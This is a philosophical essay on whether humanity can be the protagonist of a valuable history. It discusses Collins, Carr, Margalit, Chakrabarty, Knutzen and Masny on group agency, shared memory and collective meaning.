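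On Collins's definition, an unorganised group is able to produce an outcome if each member is able to do things that form part of a pattern of behaviour, and that pattern would reliably secure the outcome. The reliability condition rules out flukes. Fifty philosophers at a conference can each throw a dart at the board, but as a group they aren't able to make every dart hit the bull's-eye, because in most similar situations someone would miss. A group can, however, have an ability that it is unlikely to use. Collins thinks humanity can get everyone who is able to touch their nose to do so at four o'clock next Tuesday, although it won't. She notes that this point is politically valuable because people can't plead inability when they only lack the will.

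On her view, the members' contributions don't have to occur at the same time as the outcome, which makes it promising for a history in which generations build on one another's work. Jenner's vaccine and the field campaigns of the 1970s could belong to one pattern that secured the end of smallpox. Some cases are difficult, since a newborn can hardly contribute anything intentionally and the dead can no longer do anything new. But one could say that people across several generations were together able to eradicate the disease.

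Collins's argument against obligations is short:

1. Unorganised groups cannot make decisions.
2. Only something that can make decisions can have obligations.
3. Therefore, unorganised groups have no obligations.

The first premise might seem false if everyone on Earth decided to stop climate change. Collins replies that there would then be about eight billion decisions, with each person having the final say over one and humanity controlling none. She also considers an example from Velleman, in which one person says "I'll go for a walk if you will" and the other replies "Then I will". These statements together cause both people to go, but in her view not everything that causes behaviour is a decision to behave that way. By the same reasoning, governments that each offer to cut emissions if the others do could change the course of history without humanity making a decision.

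Collins supports the second premise by arguing that people talk about obligations to make demands and give advice, which makes sense only if the addressee can decide what to do. She imagines God or aliens broadcasting the command to halt climate change through a giant loudspeaker. No individual could simply decide to obey, because halting climate change is beyond any individual's power, and humanity could not decide at all. People talk about abilities, by contrast, to explain how outcomes come about through what agents do, and an explanation doesn't need an addressee. Collins therefore thinks a group can have abilities without having obligations.

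Some philosophers reply that the members might hold an obligation jointly, even if the group does not. Collins finds this plausible for two people who can work out what to do between them, but not for billions. She still thinks that each person has obligations because of climate change, and that facts about the whole group may determine what those obligations are.

Collins differs here from Holly Lawford-Smith, who argued in 2015 that unorganised groups have neither abilities nor obligations. Lawford-Smith asks who "we" are when people say that we must stop climate change. Sometimes the sentence is shorthand for what each person should do, but where success depends on coordination, "we" refers to nobody who could act. She proposes instead that individuals become more ready to respond to one another and help build groups that can act. She accepts the uncomfortable result that if no agent could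 have prevented a harm, it is wrong to call the harm avoidable. Collins's view has the advantage here, since she can say that humanity was able to prevent the harm even though no one controlled humanity as a whole.

Collins's result allows humanity to be the protagonist of a narrative only in a thin sense. Historians could say that humanity was able to end smallpox, and explain its end by what people did, but not that humanity resolved to end it and kept its resolution. This is a serious loss, since the politician's election redeems his years of work partly because he was working towards it. If humanity never decides on anything, it is hard to see what its own struggles would be.

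### Whether a group agent has a good of its own

Even if a world state made humanity, or at least its later generations, into an agent, we would still need to ask whether anything could be good for that agent. Wiland (2022), in *What Is Group Well-Being?*, distinguishes four views of group well-being. Eliminativists deny that groups have any. On a reductive view, a group's well-being is a mathematical function of its members' well-being, and on an independent view, it has nothing essentially to do with theirs. Partialists hold that it depends partly on theirs and partly on something else, such as the group's success in its mission.

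Wiland's answer depends on the group. He finds eliminativism plausible for people waiting outside a Walmart before it opens, since they are a mere population. The independent view may suit a corporation, which could do well by making profits whether or not its staff were happy. Humanity today seems closer to the people outside Walmart than to the corporation, though a world state might not be.

Reductive views face a problem even before narrative comes in, because it is unclear which function of members' well-being to use. Adding up well-being favours huge groups whose members are barely well off. Averaging it has a different problem, which Wiland takes from Ben Bradley. One population has a hundred moderately well-off people, while another has ninety-nine unhappy people and George, who is so well off that the second population's average is higher. It seems wrong to conclude that the second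 population is doing better.

Any such function would assign the same value to a history of earned success and a history of luck if everyone fared equally well in both, just as no weighting of scores could distinguish the politician's election from his lottery win. Anyone who thinks the difference between earned success and luck matters to humanity's own good therefore needs a partial or independent view.

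Many philosophers would object that nothing can be good for something that has no experiences. List distinguishes awareness from experience. An organisation can be aware of a fact in the sense that it has the information and can use it, as the FBI can be aware of a lead. List's university also has something like sleep, since it closes for the holidays and reopens only for emergencies. Neither example settles whether the FBI or the university has experiences.

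Whether a group can be conscious depends on what gives rise to experience. If experience requires a living brain, groups have none, except perhaps in odd thought experiments. If it requires only a central "workspace" that collects information and shares it across the system, some groups might have it. Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Using integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a physical system integrates information, List tentatively concludes that group agents are not conscious. *What it might be like to be a group agent* replies that groups could in principle integrate enough information to be conscious.

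Others question whether well-being requires experience in this way. Takahashi, in *Group well-being and the consciousness requirement*, proposes a weaker link between the two that would let groups have well-being, and *The Good Life & Group Agents* (2025) defends the view that group agents have it. Velleman's premise about caring raises the question of whether caring also requires experience. If caring about something only requires states that work as desires, a world state could care about its history. But List allows that even a thermostat might have desires in a very basic sense, and it is hard to believe that anything is good for a thermostat. If caring involves feeling, a world state would need experiences to care.

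Wiland also asks whether a group's good could be part of its members' good. In one example, two cross-country teams compete in a championship where only each team's five fastest runners count. The two sixth runners finish in the same time. The losing team's sixth runner grew up supporting the winning team and is as pleased by the result as the winning team's sixth runner. Wiland finds it plausible that the winning team's runner still benefits in a way that the other does not, simply because her team has done well. He allows that she may have to care about her team to benefit, but thinks the benefit could still come from the team's success and not from the satisfaction of her desire.

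If he is right, a history that went well for humanity could be good for people who contributed nothing to its success. But the example compares members of two teams, and every human being is on the same team. It also assumes that the team can do well or badly in its own right, which is in doubt for humanity.

If a world state had a good of its own, that good might conflict with the good of its citizens. Suppose the state sets out to settle another planet and succeeds after two centuries of failure, but the effort makes its citizens miserable. On an independent view, things may have gone very well for the state, and its long struggle may have added to its success. Yet few people would think this made up for the citizens' misery. List thinks the absence of group consciousness supports an asymmetry in normative status between group agents and individuals. If that means a group's good counts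 for much less than a person's, the state's success would do little to justify its citizens' suffering.

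## Whether humanity is a "we" with a shared memory

A family has no constitution and rarely votes, but its members say things like "we lost everything in the war and started again", and they mean more than that each of them lost something. If that is enough to make a family the protagonist of a story, humanity might be one too, without a world state or any procedure for deciding what it thinks.

### Carr's plural subject

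David Carr argues in his 1986 book *Time, Narrative, and History* that people live their own lives as stories, and that a group can do the same as a "we". Usually one or a few members tell the group's story, and it becomes the group's own only if the others accept it. One of his examples is the Gettysburg Address. In 1863, Abraham Lincoln presented the deaths in the battle as sacrifices for a project that had begun with the founding of the United States and that the living still had to finish. He was describing a narrative relation, in which what Americans did next would determine whether the soldiers had "died in vain". Those who accepted his account took it to be a story about "us".

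Carr restates his view in an interview, *The Temporality of the Life-Story* (Carr and Gołaszewski 2026). He knows that many philosophers distrust the idea of a "group mind", and says that his own version is very limited and isn't a metaphysical claim. On his view, a plural subject lasts only as long as the people in it say "we" and act on its behalf. Communities can fall apart for lack of support, so they face their own deaths, as individuals do.

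Carr requires much less of a plural subject than Pettit does. Its members can disagree about a great deal and have no agreed way to settle it. His view also helps explain how the orchestra's eighty players could share the wish that it continue. If each player only wants to keep her salary, there are eighty separate wishes. The wish is shared in a stronger sense if each wants the orchestra to continue because it is *our* orchestra, and would feel she was letting the others down by leaving. Perhaps humanity could care about its history in this way, through people who care about it as *our* history.

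But such a thin subject may have no good of its own. If a plural subject exists only in how its members think and act, it is hard to see how anything could be good for it without being good for them. *Being We* (Joachim 2026) reviews a book on the first person plural by the philosopher Dan Zahavi, who thinks a group is a way in which individual people understand one another, not a subject. A "we" of this kind might give human history a protagonist in a loose sense, while leaving individual people as the only beneficiaries.

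### How a story holds a group together

People who act together often do so for different reasons. Two neighbours might agree to restore a canal, one because she loves boats and the other because he hopes it will raise the value of his house. If house prices then collapse, he loses his reason to go on digging. The philosopher Michael Bratman calls this a problem about the stability and depth of shared agency. *We-Narratives and the Stability and Depth of Shared Agency* (Tollefsen and Gallagher 2017) suggests that the stories people tell about their joint projects help to solve it. Once the neighbours have a story about why they began and how far they have come, he has a reason to continue that doesn't depend on house prices. The paper offers this as an addition to other explanations.

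*The narrative sense of others* (Gallagher 2017) describes how Gallagher and his wife might decide to buy a car. What each of them wants can change as they talk, so the resulting plan is not simply his or hers. When they go to the dealer a week later, they could learn what to do from a list of instructions, but with a narrative they also know why they are doing it and can track their progress. *Advancing the ‘We’ Through Narrative* (Gallagher and Tollefsen 2019) argues that such narratives also help to form a group's identity.

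A story can connect people across centuries. Masons began Cologne Cathedral in 1248, and work stopped in the sixteenth century with the towers unfinished. Builders resumed in 1842 and finished in 1880. The medieval masons could not hold their successors to an agreement, but the later builders saw themselves as completing the same cathedral and followed a surviving medieval drawing of its façade. Generations of humanity could be connected in the same way if later ones took up what earlier ones had left unfinished.

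Gallagher also warns that a group's official story may be propaganda, and that even an honest one can outlast the people who made it and work against what the present members want. A story in which humanity rises from caves to spaceflight, for example, may make people who still live by hunting seem backward. As one remedy, Gallagher considers giving more weight to stories told by people outside the group. Humanity has no human outsiders, but many people are left out of the usual versions of its story, and their accounts could help correct it in a similar way.

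A group also probably doesn't need a single story. *Narratives and the Member's Perspective* (Stephan 2025) discusses meetings of Alcoholics Anonymous, where one person's account of drinking prompts another's. Members come to feel that they belong together because they recognise their own experience in other people's, without needing an agreed history of the group. Humanity could more easily be a "we" of this sort. A refugee today can recognise herself in a letter that another refugee wrote four hundred years ago. But her recognition doesn't make the earlier flight any more or less of a failure. Similar stories can create a sense of belonging without creating narrative relations, so they do little to give humanity a valuable history.

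### Who has to say "we"

Carr's condition is hard to apply to humanity because it isn't clear who the members are. If they are the people who say "we" of humanity, then the members say "we" by definition, but they may be only a small part of humanity. If they are all human beings, the condition fails, since babies don't say "we" and some adults care only about their own nation.

In the University of Copenhagen's *Selfhood is a precondition for true community* (2025), Zahavi says that objective markers can put someone in a class or a blood group, but that to be part of a "we" a person has to experience herself as "one of us". Being human would therefore not be enough. He doesn't think members must all have met. Nations and religions hold together through shared rituals, traditions and expectations, and according to Joachim, Zahavi allows that members of a group may not know of each other's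 existence, as long as there is some interaction among them. So humanity's size isn't a decisive objection to its being a "we". A woman in Lima and a man in Lagos could belong to the same "we", but both would have to identify with it.

People wouldn't have to think and act as members of humanity all the time, since Portuguese people are still Portuguese when they are asleep. A sensible standard is that they do so when something depends on it. In 2012 the psychologists Sam McFarland, Matthew Webb and Derek Brown published a questionnaire on identification with all humanity, which provides some evidence about this. One item measures how often people use the word "we" for their community, for their country and for people all over the world. Those who identified more with humanity were also more willing to give to international relief, which is at least a small way of acting in its name.

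A 2016 GlobeScan poll for the BBC found that 51 per cent of people across 18 countries saw themselves more as global citizens than as citizens of their own country. The figure was 73 per cent in Nigeria but only 30 per cent in Germany. Results like these make it difficult to maintain that hardly anyone thinks of humanity as "we", but they do not establish that half the world already forms a plural subject. "Global citizen" may suggest foreign travel to one person and a duty to strangers to another, and people can agree with an interviewer without committing themselves to anything.

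No survey can include the dead. A farmer in 3000 BC may have had no idea of humanity as a whole. If she had none, she never thought of herself as part of it, and on Zahavi's view she wasn't a member of any such "we". Hedges, in *We and us*, describes Margaret Gilbert's distinction between two uses of "we". A "we" is tendentious when the speaker assumes that other people belong to it and they have neither agreed nor refused. It becomes full-blooded if they agree. Living people can include the farmer in their "we", but she can neither agree nor refuse, so a "we" that includes people from the Bronze Age will always be tendentious.

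National histories routinely assign people to groups they would not have recognized. French people, for example, count many medieval peasants as French, though the peasants would have been puzzled by the description. This shows how living people think about the peasants, but it doesn't establish which group the peasants belonged to. The practice can also be presumptuous. An Aztec who died defending Tenochtitlan against Hernán Cortés in 1521 might have objected strongly to being included in a "we" with Cortés.

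It seems better to say that the farmer is part of what the story is about, but not part of the "we" that tells it. That "we" would then be much younger than the species, and the species might outlive it. If nobody in the year 2500 thought of humanity as "we", humanity in Carr's sense would no longer exist, even with ten billion people alive.

### Who remembers the kulaks

A "we" presumably has a past only if its members remember one. In *The Ethics of Memory*, Margalit (2002) asks whether humanity could have such a shared memory. He distinguishes thick relations, such as those between friends, relatives or compatriots, from the thin relation that holds between any two human beings. Thick relations depend on a shared past and call for caring and loyalty, while thin relations call for respect. Margalit uses "ethics" for what people owe each other in thick relations and "morality" for what they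 owe each other in thin ones. Whether humanity can be an ethical community therefore depends on whether people can care about all other human beings roughly as they care about their own, and share memories with them.

Margalit writes that "humanity is not a community of memory", though he thinks it may become one. Writing world history won't achieve this by itself, because historians look for independent evidence about an event, whereas a community may keep a memory alive through ritual and protect it from evidence that contradicts it. The living members of a community of memory also remain attached to its dead.

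His hardest case is the kulaks, the better-off Russian peasants whom Stalin ordered "liquidated" in 1929. After the revolution of 1905, the tsarist government had tried to create a class of loyal peasants by making them owners of medium-sized farms. The kulaks shared economic interests but never became a community with shared memories. The Armenians and Jews who were murdered have peoples who mourn them as their own. If the kulaks have no such people, perhaps nobody remembers them unless humanity as a whole does.

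Margalit doesn't think distance is what prevents humanity from caring. A child can care about a mother he has never seen, while the priest and the Levite in the parable of the Good Samaritan see the injured man and walk past. Most members of a nation never meet, but they imagine the nation as an extended family, and Margalit sees no obvious reason why people couldn't imagine the "family of man" the same way.

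He takes more seriously an argument that a community of caring needs outsiders:

1. Caring about some people makes sense only in contrast to others about whom one doesn't care.
2. Humanity includes everyone, so nobody is left to provide the contrast.
3. Therefore, humanity cannot be a community of caring.

If this is right, a caring humanity is logically impossible, however kind people become. The example of nations seems to support the argument. Margalit recalls an old definition of a nation as a society with a common delusion about its ancestry and a common hatred of its neighbours. Humanity has a better claim to common ancestry than most nations, since people really do have common ancestors. But Margalit admits that there is some truth in the remark about hatred, because solidarity in many nations has depended on hating their neighbours.

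Margalit replies that even if the concept of caring needs a contrast, the contrast doesn't have to exist. Genesis describes darkness before God creates light, and the description makes sense because light is possible. In the same way, it is enough that people can conceive of someone they would not care for. He concludes that a human community of caring and shared memory is conceptually possible.

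The reply works against the logical argument, but people may still have a psychological need for real outsiders. In 1987 Ronald Reagan told the United Nations that the world's differences would quickly vanish if it faced an alien threat. Many people have imagined such a threat, but that has not ended their differences. Hedges offers some reason to think that a "we" can do without outsiders. Two friends talking intimately on a walk already experience the talk as something they are doing together. If they notice an eavesdropper, they become aware of themselves as a pair being observed. Hedges calls this second experience one of "us", and thinks that only it depends on a third party. If so, humanity could be a "we" without an outside observer. But humanity has eight billion members, and Hedges himself notes that accounts based on face-to-face pairs have trouble with large, scattered groups.

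### Margalit's practical doubts

Because a universal ethical community is so difficult to achieve, Margalit proposes as a second best that people ought to share a minimal memory of crimes such as mass extermination and enslavement, even if only respect binds them to one another. Hitler is supposed to have asked who still remembered the Armenians, and Margalit thinks the answer should have been "We all do." The worst of these crimes attack the idea that all people share a common humanity, which is the foundation of morality. Margalit thinks it would also be good to remember moments of human nobility, but he considers promoting morality only highly desirable, while protecting it is a must.

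He explains why even this would be hard. Someone has to store the memories and pass them on, and the institutions that do it for all humanity are likely to be bureaucratic and soulless. Memories also need to be connected to other memories. A person who has heard of the My Lai massacre but knows nothing else about the Vietnam War doesn't remember much. And people would tend to remember what happened in rich countries. Margalit observed in 2002 that the memory of Kosovo had overshadowed that of Rwanda, where far more people died. Atrocities in Europe might come to seem morally more important simply because they were better remembered.

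Margalit also criticizes a proposal to inscribe the commandment against killing in Hebrew on the Holocaust memorial in Berlin, as a message from humanity to humanity. He objects that Germans can't speak for humanity about this crime, because they are connected to the people who committed it. A monument to "human beings" also leaves out that many of the victims would have called themselves Jews. He thinks it is more promising to work through families, nations and religious communities that already have memories, even painful ones.

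He concludes that humanity could in principle become an ethical community with a shared memory, and that people shouldn't give up the ideal. But he thinks this would be very hard in practice, and he admits that he doesn't know how to create even the minimal moral memory.

Margalit's doubt about disconnected memories is the most serious one for narrative value. He describes the crimes that humanity should remember as warning signposts, and separate warnings don't yet form a story. Some people have connected such events, though. The lawyer Raphael Lemkin had both the Armenians and the Jews in mind when he coined the word "genocide", and in 1948 the United Nations adopted a convention against it. Anyone who knows this can see the two crimes as parts of one history, in which people slowly learned to name and forbid what had happened. But the convention protects only national, ethnic, racial and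 religious groups, not economic classes, so the kulaks, as kulaks, were left out again.

### Danger without a common identity

The historian Dipesh Chakrabarty doubts that people could ever recognise themselves in the history of their species. In *The climate of history*, which Eurozine republished in 2009, he starts from the idea that historians understand the past by reconstructing other people's experience. Readers can imagine working in an early cotton mill, but they can't imagine what it was like to be *Homo sapiens*, because nobody has ever had that experience. People can infer that they belong to a species, but "one never experiences being a concept".

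Yet he thinks that climate change forces people to see themselves this way. Human beings have become a geological force without anyone intending it. Chakrabarty contrasts this with nuclear war, which would follow from a decision by those in power. Critics on the left might object that talk of "the species" spreads the blame to poor people who have emitted almost nothing. He agrees that rich countries bear more responsibility and that explaining the crisis requires a history of capitalism. But farming depends on a range of temperatures that has lasted since the end of the Ice Age, and losing it would endanger human life under any economic system.

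So people have a danger in common. Chakrabarty calls for "a global approach to politics without the myth of a global identity" and provisionally names this way of thinking "negative universal history". It is universal because the catastrophe concerns everyone, and negative, roughly, because, unlike the philosopher Hegel's account of world history, it doesn't absorb people's differences into some larger identity.

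Chakrabarty's point about experience counts less against Carr than it may seem, because nobody experiences being a nation either. A Norwegian experiences parades, school lessons and winter evenings, and comes to think of them as part of "our" life. Carr needs people to say "we" of humanity and act accordingly, and they could do that without knowing what it is like to be a species. Chakrabarty's stronger point is that shared danger doesn't by itself produce a "we". Passengers on a sinking ship may help one another or fight for places in the boats. He says climate change, unlike the crises of capitalism, leaves no lifeboats for the rich, and cites fires in wealthy parts of California. But rich people can often rebuild or move, so even the danger is less equally shared than he suggests.

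### The Moon landing and smallpox

Perhaps people are more willing to say "we" of a success. Michael Collins, who stayed in orbit while Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin walked on the Moon in 1969, later toured the world with them. He recalled that he had expected people to say "you Americans did it", but everywhere they said "we did it". About 600 million people had watched the landing, roughly a sixth of everyone alive. In *Agency and Identity in the Collective Self*, Shteynberg, Hirsh and colleagues distinguish having traits in common from sharing a point of view on something, whether people are attending to it, feeling something about it or acting on it. By the second standard, the viewers may briefly have been a "we", whatever their nationality.

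However, this "we" was made up of spectators. The people who built and flew the spacecraft were mostly working for the United States, which was trying to beat the Soviet Union, and the astronauts planted an American flag. It is also easy to share in a triumph. If Armstrong and Aldrin had died on the Moon, people in Rome or Bombay might not have told Collins that "we" had failed. Football supporters are known for saying "we won" after a victory but "they lost" after a defeat. A protagonist has to own its failures too, particularly if later success is supposed to redeem them.

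The eradication of smallpox is a better example because so many people took part. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign in 1958, and both superpowers supported it during the Cold War. Health workers in dozens of countries worked for years towards a goal that no country could reach alone, since the disease could return from another country. They had the kind of story that Tollefsen and Gallagher describe, with a purpose, a record of progress and an ending to work towards. In 1980 the World Health Assembly announced that "the world and all its peoples have won freedom from smallpox".

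That sentence names all the world's peoples as the winners, but government delegates wrote it on their behalf. In the last years of the campaign, some vaccinators in South Asia broke into houses at night and held people down to vaccinate them. The people held down gained as much from the end of smallpox as anyone did, but it would be odd to tell them that they had been acting in humanity's name.

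## The view that a history can be valuable without a protagonist

Perhaps humanity's history can be valuable even if humanity can't act and no one can speak for it. A fairer distribution of goods can make a society better even if the society has no mind, and a history might likewise be better because people finish what earlier people began. Its value would then be impersonal. Individuals would do all the acting and caring, and humanity would only be the topic of the story.

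### An adventure and a network of projects

Bennett (1978) came close to this view in *On maximizing happiness*. He thought that nobody misses out if a happy person never comes to exist, so he needed another reason to want humanity to continue, and he pointed to its great "biological and spiritual adventure". According to Knutzen, he also raised the possibility of a duty to finish "important business", which other duties could outweigh. Sikora and Barry (1978) printed his essay in *Obligations to Future Generations* under the question of whether to place intrinsic value on the preservation of mankind. Bennett declined to answer yes, since he described his stand as a personal preference. If he was right about that, someone who finds the adventure tedious isn't making a mistake.

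*Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?* (Adams 1989) goes further, holding that caring about the human future is not morally optional. It discusses a puzzle from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. Suppose a government uses up natural resources so fast that people living three centuries later have poorer lives. The policy also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so nobody alive by then would have existed under a thriftier policy. As long as these people's lives are worth living, the policy hasn't made any of them worse off, yet it still seems wrong.

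Parfit hoped to solve the puzzle with a better theory of what makes one outcome better than another. Adams suggests starting instead from a commitment to humanity's future as "a vast project, or network of overlapping projects". On this view, the wasteful policy is wrong because it damages the project, regardless of who turns out to be alive.

The network includes the pursuit of a more just and peaceful society, science, philosophy, the arts, and people's hopes for their children and grandchildren. A potter in Korea and an astronomer in Chile may have no project in common, but each shares projects with people who share other projects with someone else. Being part of this network requires much less than being part of a "we", because the potter never has to think of herself as a member of humanity. But Adams describes the whole as a project that the human race generally shares, and overlap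 alone doesn't show that anyone shares the whole.

Adams compares the shape of human history to the shape of a life. Suppose that people in 2500 would be equally well off in two futures. In one they have developed the sciences and traditions that exist now, and in the other they have started again from nothing after a collapse. Adams thinks that how people got there matters, as well as their quality of life. He also holds that beings from another planet who understood the human project would owe it respect. These beings have no part in the project, but they could respect it simply because it matters to the people in it, as one might respect a neighbour's stamp collection without thinking that the world is better for containing it. Their respect therefore need not imply that the project has impersonal value. Adams leaves the defence of his claims to other work.

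### Projects that people can finish

Knutzen tries to explain what is good about continuing the adventure without appealing to preference. He begins with the idea that culture should develop and not only survive. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that extinction would be bad because people are attached to the human way of life and want the things they value to last. On that view, it would be just as good for each generation to live in a culture that never changed again. Bennett reacted differently because he thought humanity hadn't finished.

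Knutzen calls a project telic if it has a definable goal that people can get closer to, even if they never reach it. Science is telic because its goal is the systematic comprehension of nature. Art seems to have no such goal. After visiting the painted cave at Lascaux, Picasso reportedly said, "We have learned nothing in twelve thousand years." It can still be good to keep making art, and Knutzen calls this kind of value perpetuation-value. Only a telic project can have progress-value, the value of completing it or bringing it closer to completion.

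The goal must also be worth reaching. A climber fifty metres from a summit doesn't have a reason to go on just because she is nearly there. The project must already be under way, because Knutzen isn't claiming that the universe is better the more achievements it contains. If humanity had never begun any telic project, or had finished them all, his argument would give no reason to regret its extinction. He accepts this because he is offering one reason among several.

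He thinks that moral goals don't explain why humanity should go on. Feeding everyone may be more urgent than sending another probe into space, but whether people have enough to eat matters only if there are people, and extinction would end hunger too. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere, by contrast, requires someone to be around.

This emphasis on science makes it more pressing to ask whose business is unfinished. Knutzen treats "humanity's business" as a placeholder. He also answers that a project doesn't have to belong to everyone for its abandonment to be a loss, and that science is at least meant to be open to all. He thinks people need to settle conflicts between worthwhile projects as questions of justice. For example, when astronomers planned to build the Thirty Meter Telescope on Mauna Kea in Hawaii, many Native Hawaiians objected because the mountain is sacred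 to them. Both the telescope and the traditions might count as humanity's business, so the phrase can't settle who should give way. It still works well enough for an impersonal value, because whether a cathedral is unfinished doesn't depend on who was building it.

### More meaning and less welfare

Finishing such projects might be good because it makes people better off. Ord, for example, describes humanity's future partly as an ascent towards a higher quality of life. Knutzen finds this explanation natural, but he thinks people who share Bennett's reaction are responding instead to how meaningful humanity's future would be.

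He imagines that a million years from now culture stops developing because no further significant change is possible. People still have friends, think about quantum physics and make art, so their lives can be full of meaning. But their future lacks a second kind of meaning, called collective meaningfulness, because nothing in it leads to anything new. Collective meaningfulness is therefore not the sum of the meaning in individual lives.

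Knutzen separates meaning from welfare by supposing that scientific progress makes nobody better off. He asks whether finding a unified theory of all physical forces would still be meaningful, and thinks it obviously would. A sceptic may suspect that readers can't imagine such a case, because it is hard to picture physicists finding the theory without picturing their delight. People may likewise never really imagine that Velleman's two lives contain equal amounts of well-being.

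He then compares futures in which people would have to give up welfare for meaning. He gives no figures, but some made-up ones show how the cases work. Assume that every life is equally good:

| Future | Generations | People in each | Total lives | Cultural progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and stagnant | 1,000 | 10 billion | 10 trillion | Little |
| Short and inventive | 100 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | As much as humanity is capable of |
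| Short and crowded | 100 | 100 billion | 10 trillion | Some |
| Long and sparse | 500 | 2 billion | 1 trillion | Much more |

The long, stagnant future contains ten times as much welfare as the short, inventive one, but the inventive one seems more meaningful. Likewise, the crowded future contains ten times as much welfare as the sparse one, but people in the sparse one get further with their projects. Knutzen thinks that if someone can rationally choose the more meaningful future in such cases, meaning is something other than welfare.

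These cases won't persuade a committed welfarist, who will say that giving up nine trillion good lives for a complete physics is a terrible mistake. The choice is easier for someone who agrees with Bennett that nobody misses out when a happy life never begins. Knutzen doesn't say how much welfare a meaningful history is worth, and he allows that welfare might almost always outweigh it. That keeps his claim modest, but it doesn't answer the objection that there is no plausible way to settle conflicts between welfare and any further value.

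### A pattern of lights

Knutzen raises another objection to his own view. Suppose people pass a light from person to person across a continent, making a pattern that would look beautiful from space. The exercise is pointless, because nobody will ever see the pattern from there and taking part does nothing for the people holding the lights. Perhaps a pattern of discoveries over thousands of years is equally pointless unless it makes people's lives better.

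He replies that science, unlike the lights, pursues something worth having and is a collective achievement. People can understand the project and identify with it, and taking part can give their lives meaning. He adds that anyone who insists that culture is pointless without welfare is only restating the welfarist view.

This does show a difference, but much of it concerns individual people. Imagine that a thousand clerks each work out one line of a mathematical proof by following a rule. None of them understands the proof or cares about it, and nobody ever reads the finished version. They have pursued something worth having, yet the exercise seems almost as pointless as the lights. So collective meaningfulness probably depends on people who care, but that doesn't make it a personal good. Fairness also depends on people, because it involves comparing their shares, and those who value it don't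 think it is simply good for one of them.

### If humanity's meaning is like a person's

The idea of meaning comes from work on individual lives. Wolf (2010), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, argues that a life has meaning when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness" and the person can act on that attraction. A woman who loves wetlands and spends her weekends restoring one meets this standard. She wouldn't meet it if her passion were counting blades of grass, which isn't worth much, if she restored the wetland only for the pay, or if she only admired it from her window. Wolf distinguishes meaning from happiness and morality.

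Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, asks what follows if collective meaning works the same way. On Wolf's view, a project doesn't need an end point. People think of Mother Teresa, Einstein or Cézanne as examples of meaningful lives, and Cézanne's life was meaningful for reasons other than bringing painting closer to completion. Masny infers that humanity can find meaning in art and moral work as well as in science. Finishing the Sagrada Família, the Barcelona church begun in 1882, wouldn't finish art, and even laws against slavery take constant effort to uphold. People would therefore still have a reason to keep humanity going after completing science.

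A project also does not have to be under way already. Wolf describes a character called the Blob, who lives in "hazy passivity". Such a person has a reason to find something worth doing. Masny argues by analogy that a humanity that had never attempted science, art or justice would have a reason to begin, and that extinction would be bad because it would remove the chance. He counts this conclusion in favour of the analogy, since Knutzen admits that his own verdict on such a humanity may seem very implausible.

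The two philosophers also disagree about time. Knutzen complains that the welfare view treats time like space, because it implies that a single enormous generation would be better than a trillion smaller ones if it produced more good lives. He thinks his own view is essentially historical. Masny replies with two futures in which billions of people complete science through equal effort and cooperation. It takes them five decades in one future and five thousand years in the other, with fewer people working at any one time. Other things being equal, he finds these futures about equally meaningful. He allows that completing science in a series of small steps might be more meaningful than completing it in one giant leap. But he thinks this would only show that evenness has value, and someone who holds the welfare view could also prefer to spread happy lives evenly over time.

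Masny seems right that duration by itself adds nothing. Knutzen's own trade-off cases suggest the same, since the more meaningful future is sometimes the shorter one. But evenness doesn't explain the appeal of small steps, because happy lives could be evenly spaced and still be unrelated. Each step in a science helps make the next one possible. This also limits how far time is like space. A trillion happy lives could go on at once on different planets, but the steps of a science can't, because nobody can build on a result before someone has found it. A history that takes fifty years may be as good as one that takes five thousand, but in either case some order of events is necessary.

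### Who has to care

Masny concludes that if collective meaning really parallels individual meaning, its character is quite different from what Knutzen describes. If Knutzen's description is correct, Masny argues, the two aren't parallel, and Knutzen needs a new account of what collective meaning is and why it differs from individual meaning.

Wolf's account of meaning requires someone who cares about a project and engages in it. If collective meaning has the same structure, it seems that humanity itself must care and engage, so the view needs a protagonist after all. Knutzen denies that he needs one, since a relay runner can want her team to win without believing in a team over and above its members. But the runner's commitment gives meaning to her own life, and it is less clear what gives meaning to the history.

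Knutzen tentatively suggests that a collective project might need only sufficiently many people who find it meaningful. A person's life can be meaningful despite spells of boredom and doubt, and a collective project may likewise be meaningful even if some people are indifferent to it. But how many people are enough? In 2018 UNESCO counted the equivalent of about 8.9 million full-time researchers, a little over one person in a thousand. Someone who gave the same fraction of each year to the violin would play for about ten hours, and nobody would say that the violin gave her life its meaning. The comparison somewhat understates involvement in science, because teachers, taxpayers and readers of popular books also support it or take an interest. Even a generous count would leave out most people who have ever lived.

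A bigger problem is that the bored evenings and the enthusiastic mornings belong to the same person. Suppose that conscripts do all the scientific work and hate it, while millions of people who never enter a laboratory follow the results with passion. The conscripts are engaged in the work and the followers care about it, but nobody does both. This looks more like forced labour that other people enjoy following than a meaningful history. For the history to be meaningful, many of the people who do the work must also care about it.

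Engagement scattered across many people can meet that condition. Many scientists care about understanding nature, work at it and use one another's results. Their shared project connects these efforts, but no single subject cares about the project and carries it out, so the parallel with an individual life largely fails.

The comparison between a life and a history also fails when we consider why meaning matters. According to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019), Wolf thinks that people who recognise their insignificance in the universe also recognise that their own point of view is only one of many. A life devoted only to one's own fulfilment then looks silly, as if one's own happiness were all that mattered. A person can avoid this mistake by caring about something of independent worth. A history has no point of view and so can't make the mistake, which means that this reason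 for wanting meaning in a life doesn't apply to a history.

A believer in impersonal value could accept all this and give up the analogy. They might say instead that a history is better when people pursue something worthwhile because they see its worth, and later people succeed by means of what earlier people did. This can happen without anyone caring about the whole of history. The view is coherent, and no stranger than the claim that fairness makes a society better. But its appeal can't come from Cézanne or the Blob, so its defenders need examples that would persuade people who don't already find the human adventure exciting.

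### Achievement or narrative

Even if completing science has impersonal value, this may only be the value of a great achievement. Suppose that people found a complete theory of nature in a library left by aliens. They would know as much as people who had worked it out themselves. If their history is still worse, the simplest explanation is that finding a book is a smaller achievement than completing science. A similar question arises about getting the answers from an AI system. Some philosophers hold that even within a single life, achievement explains all of the value attributed to narrative.

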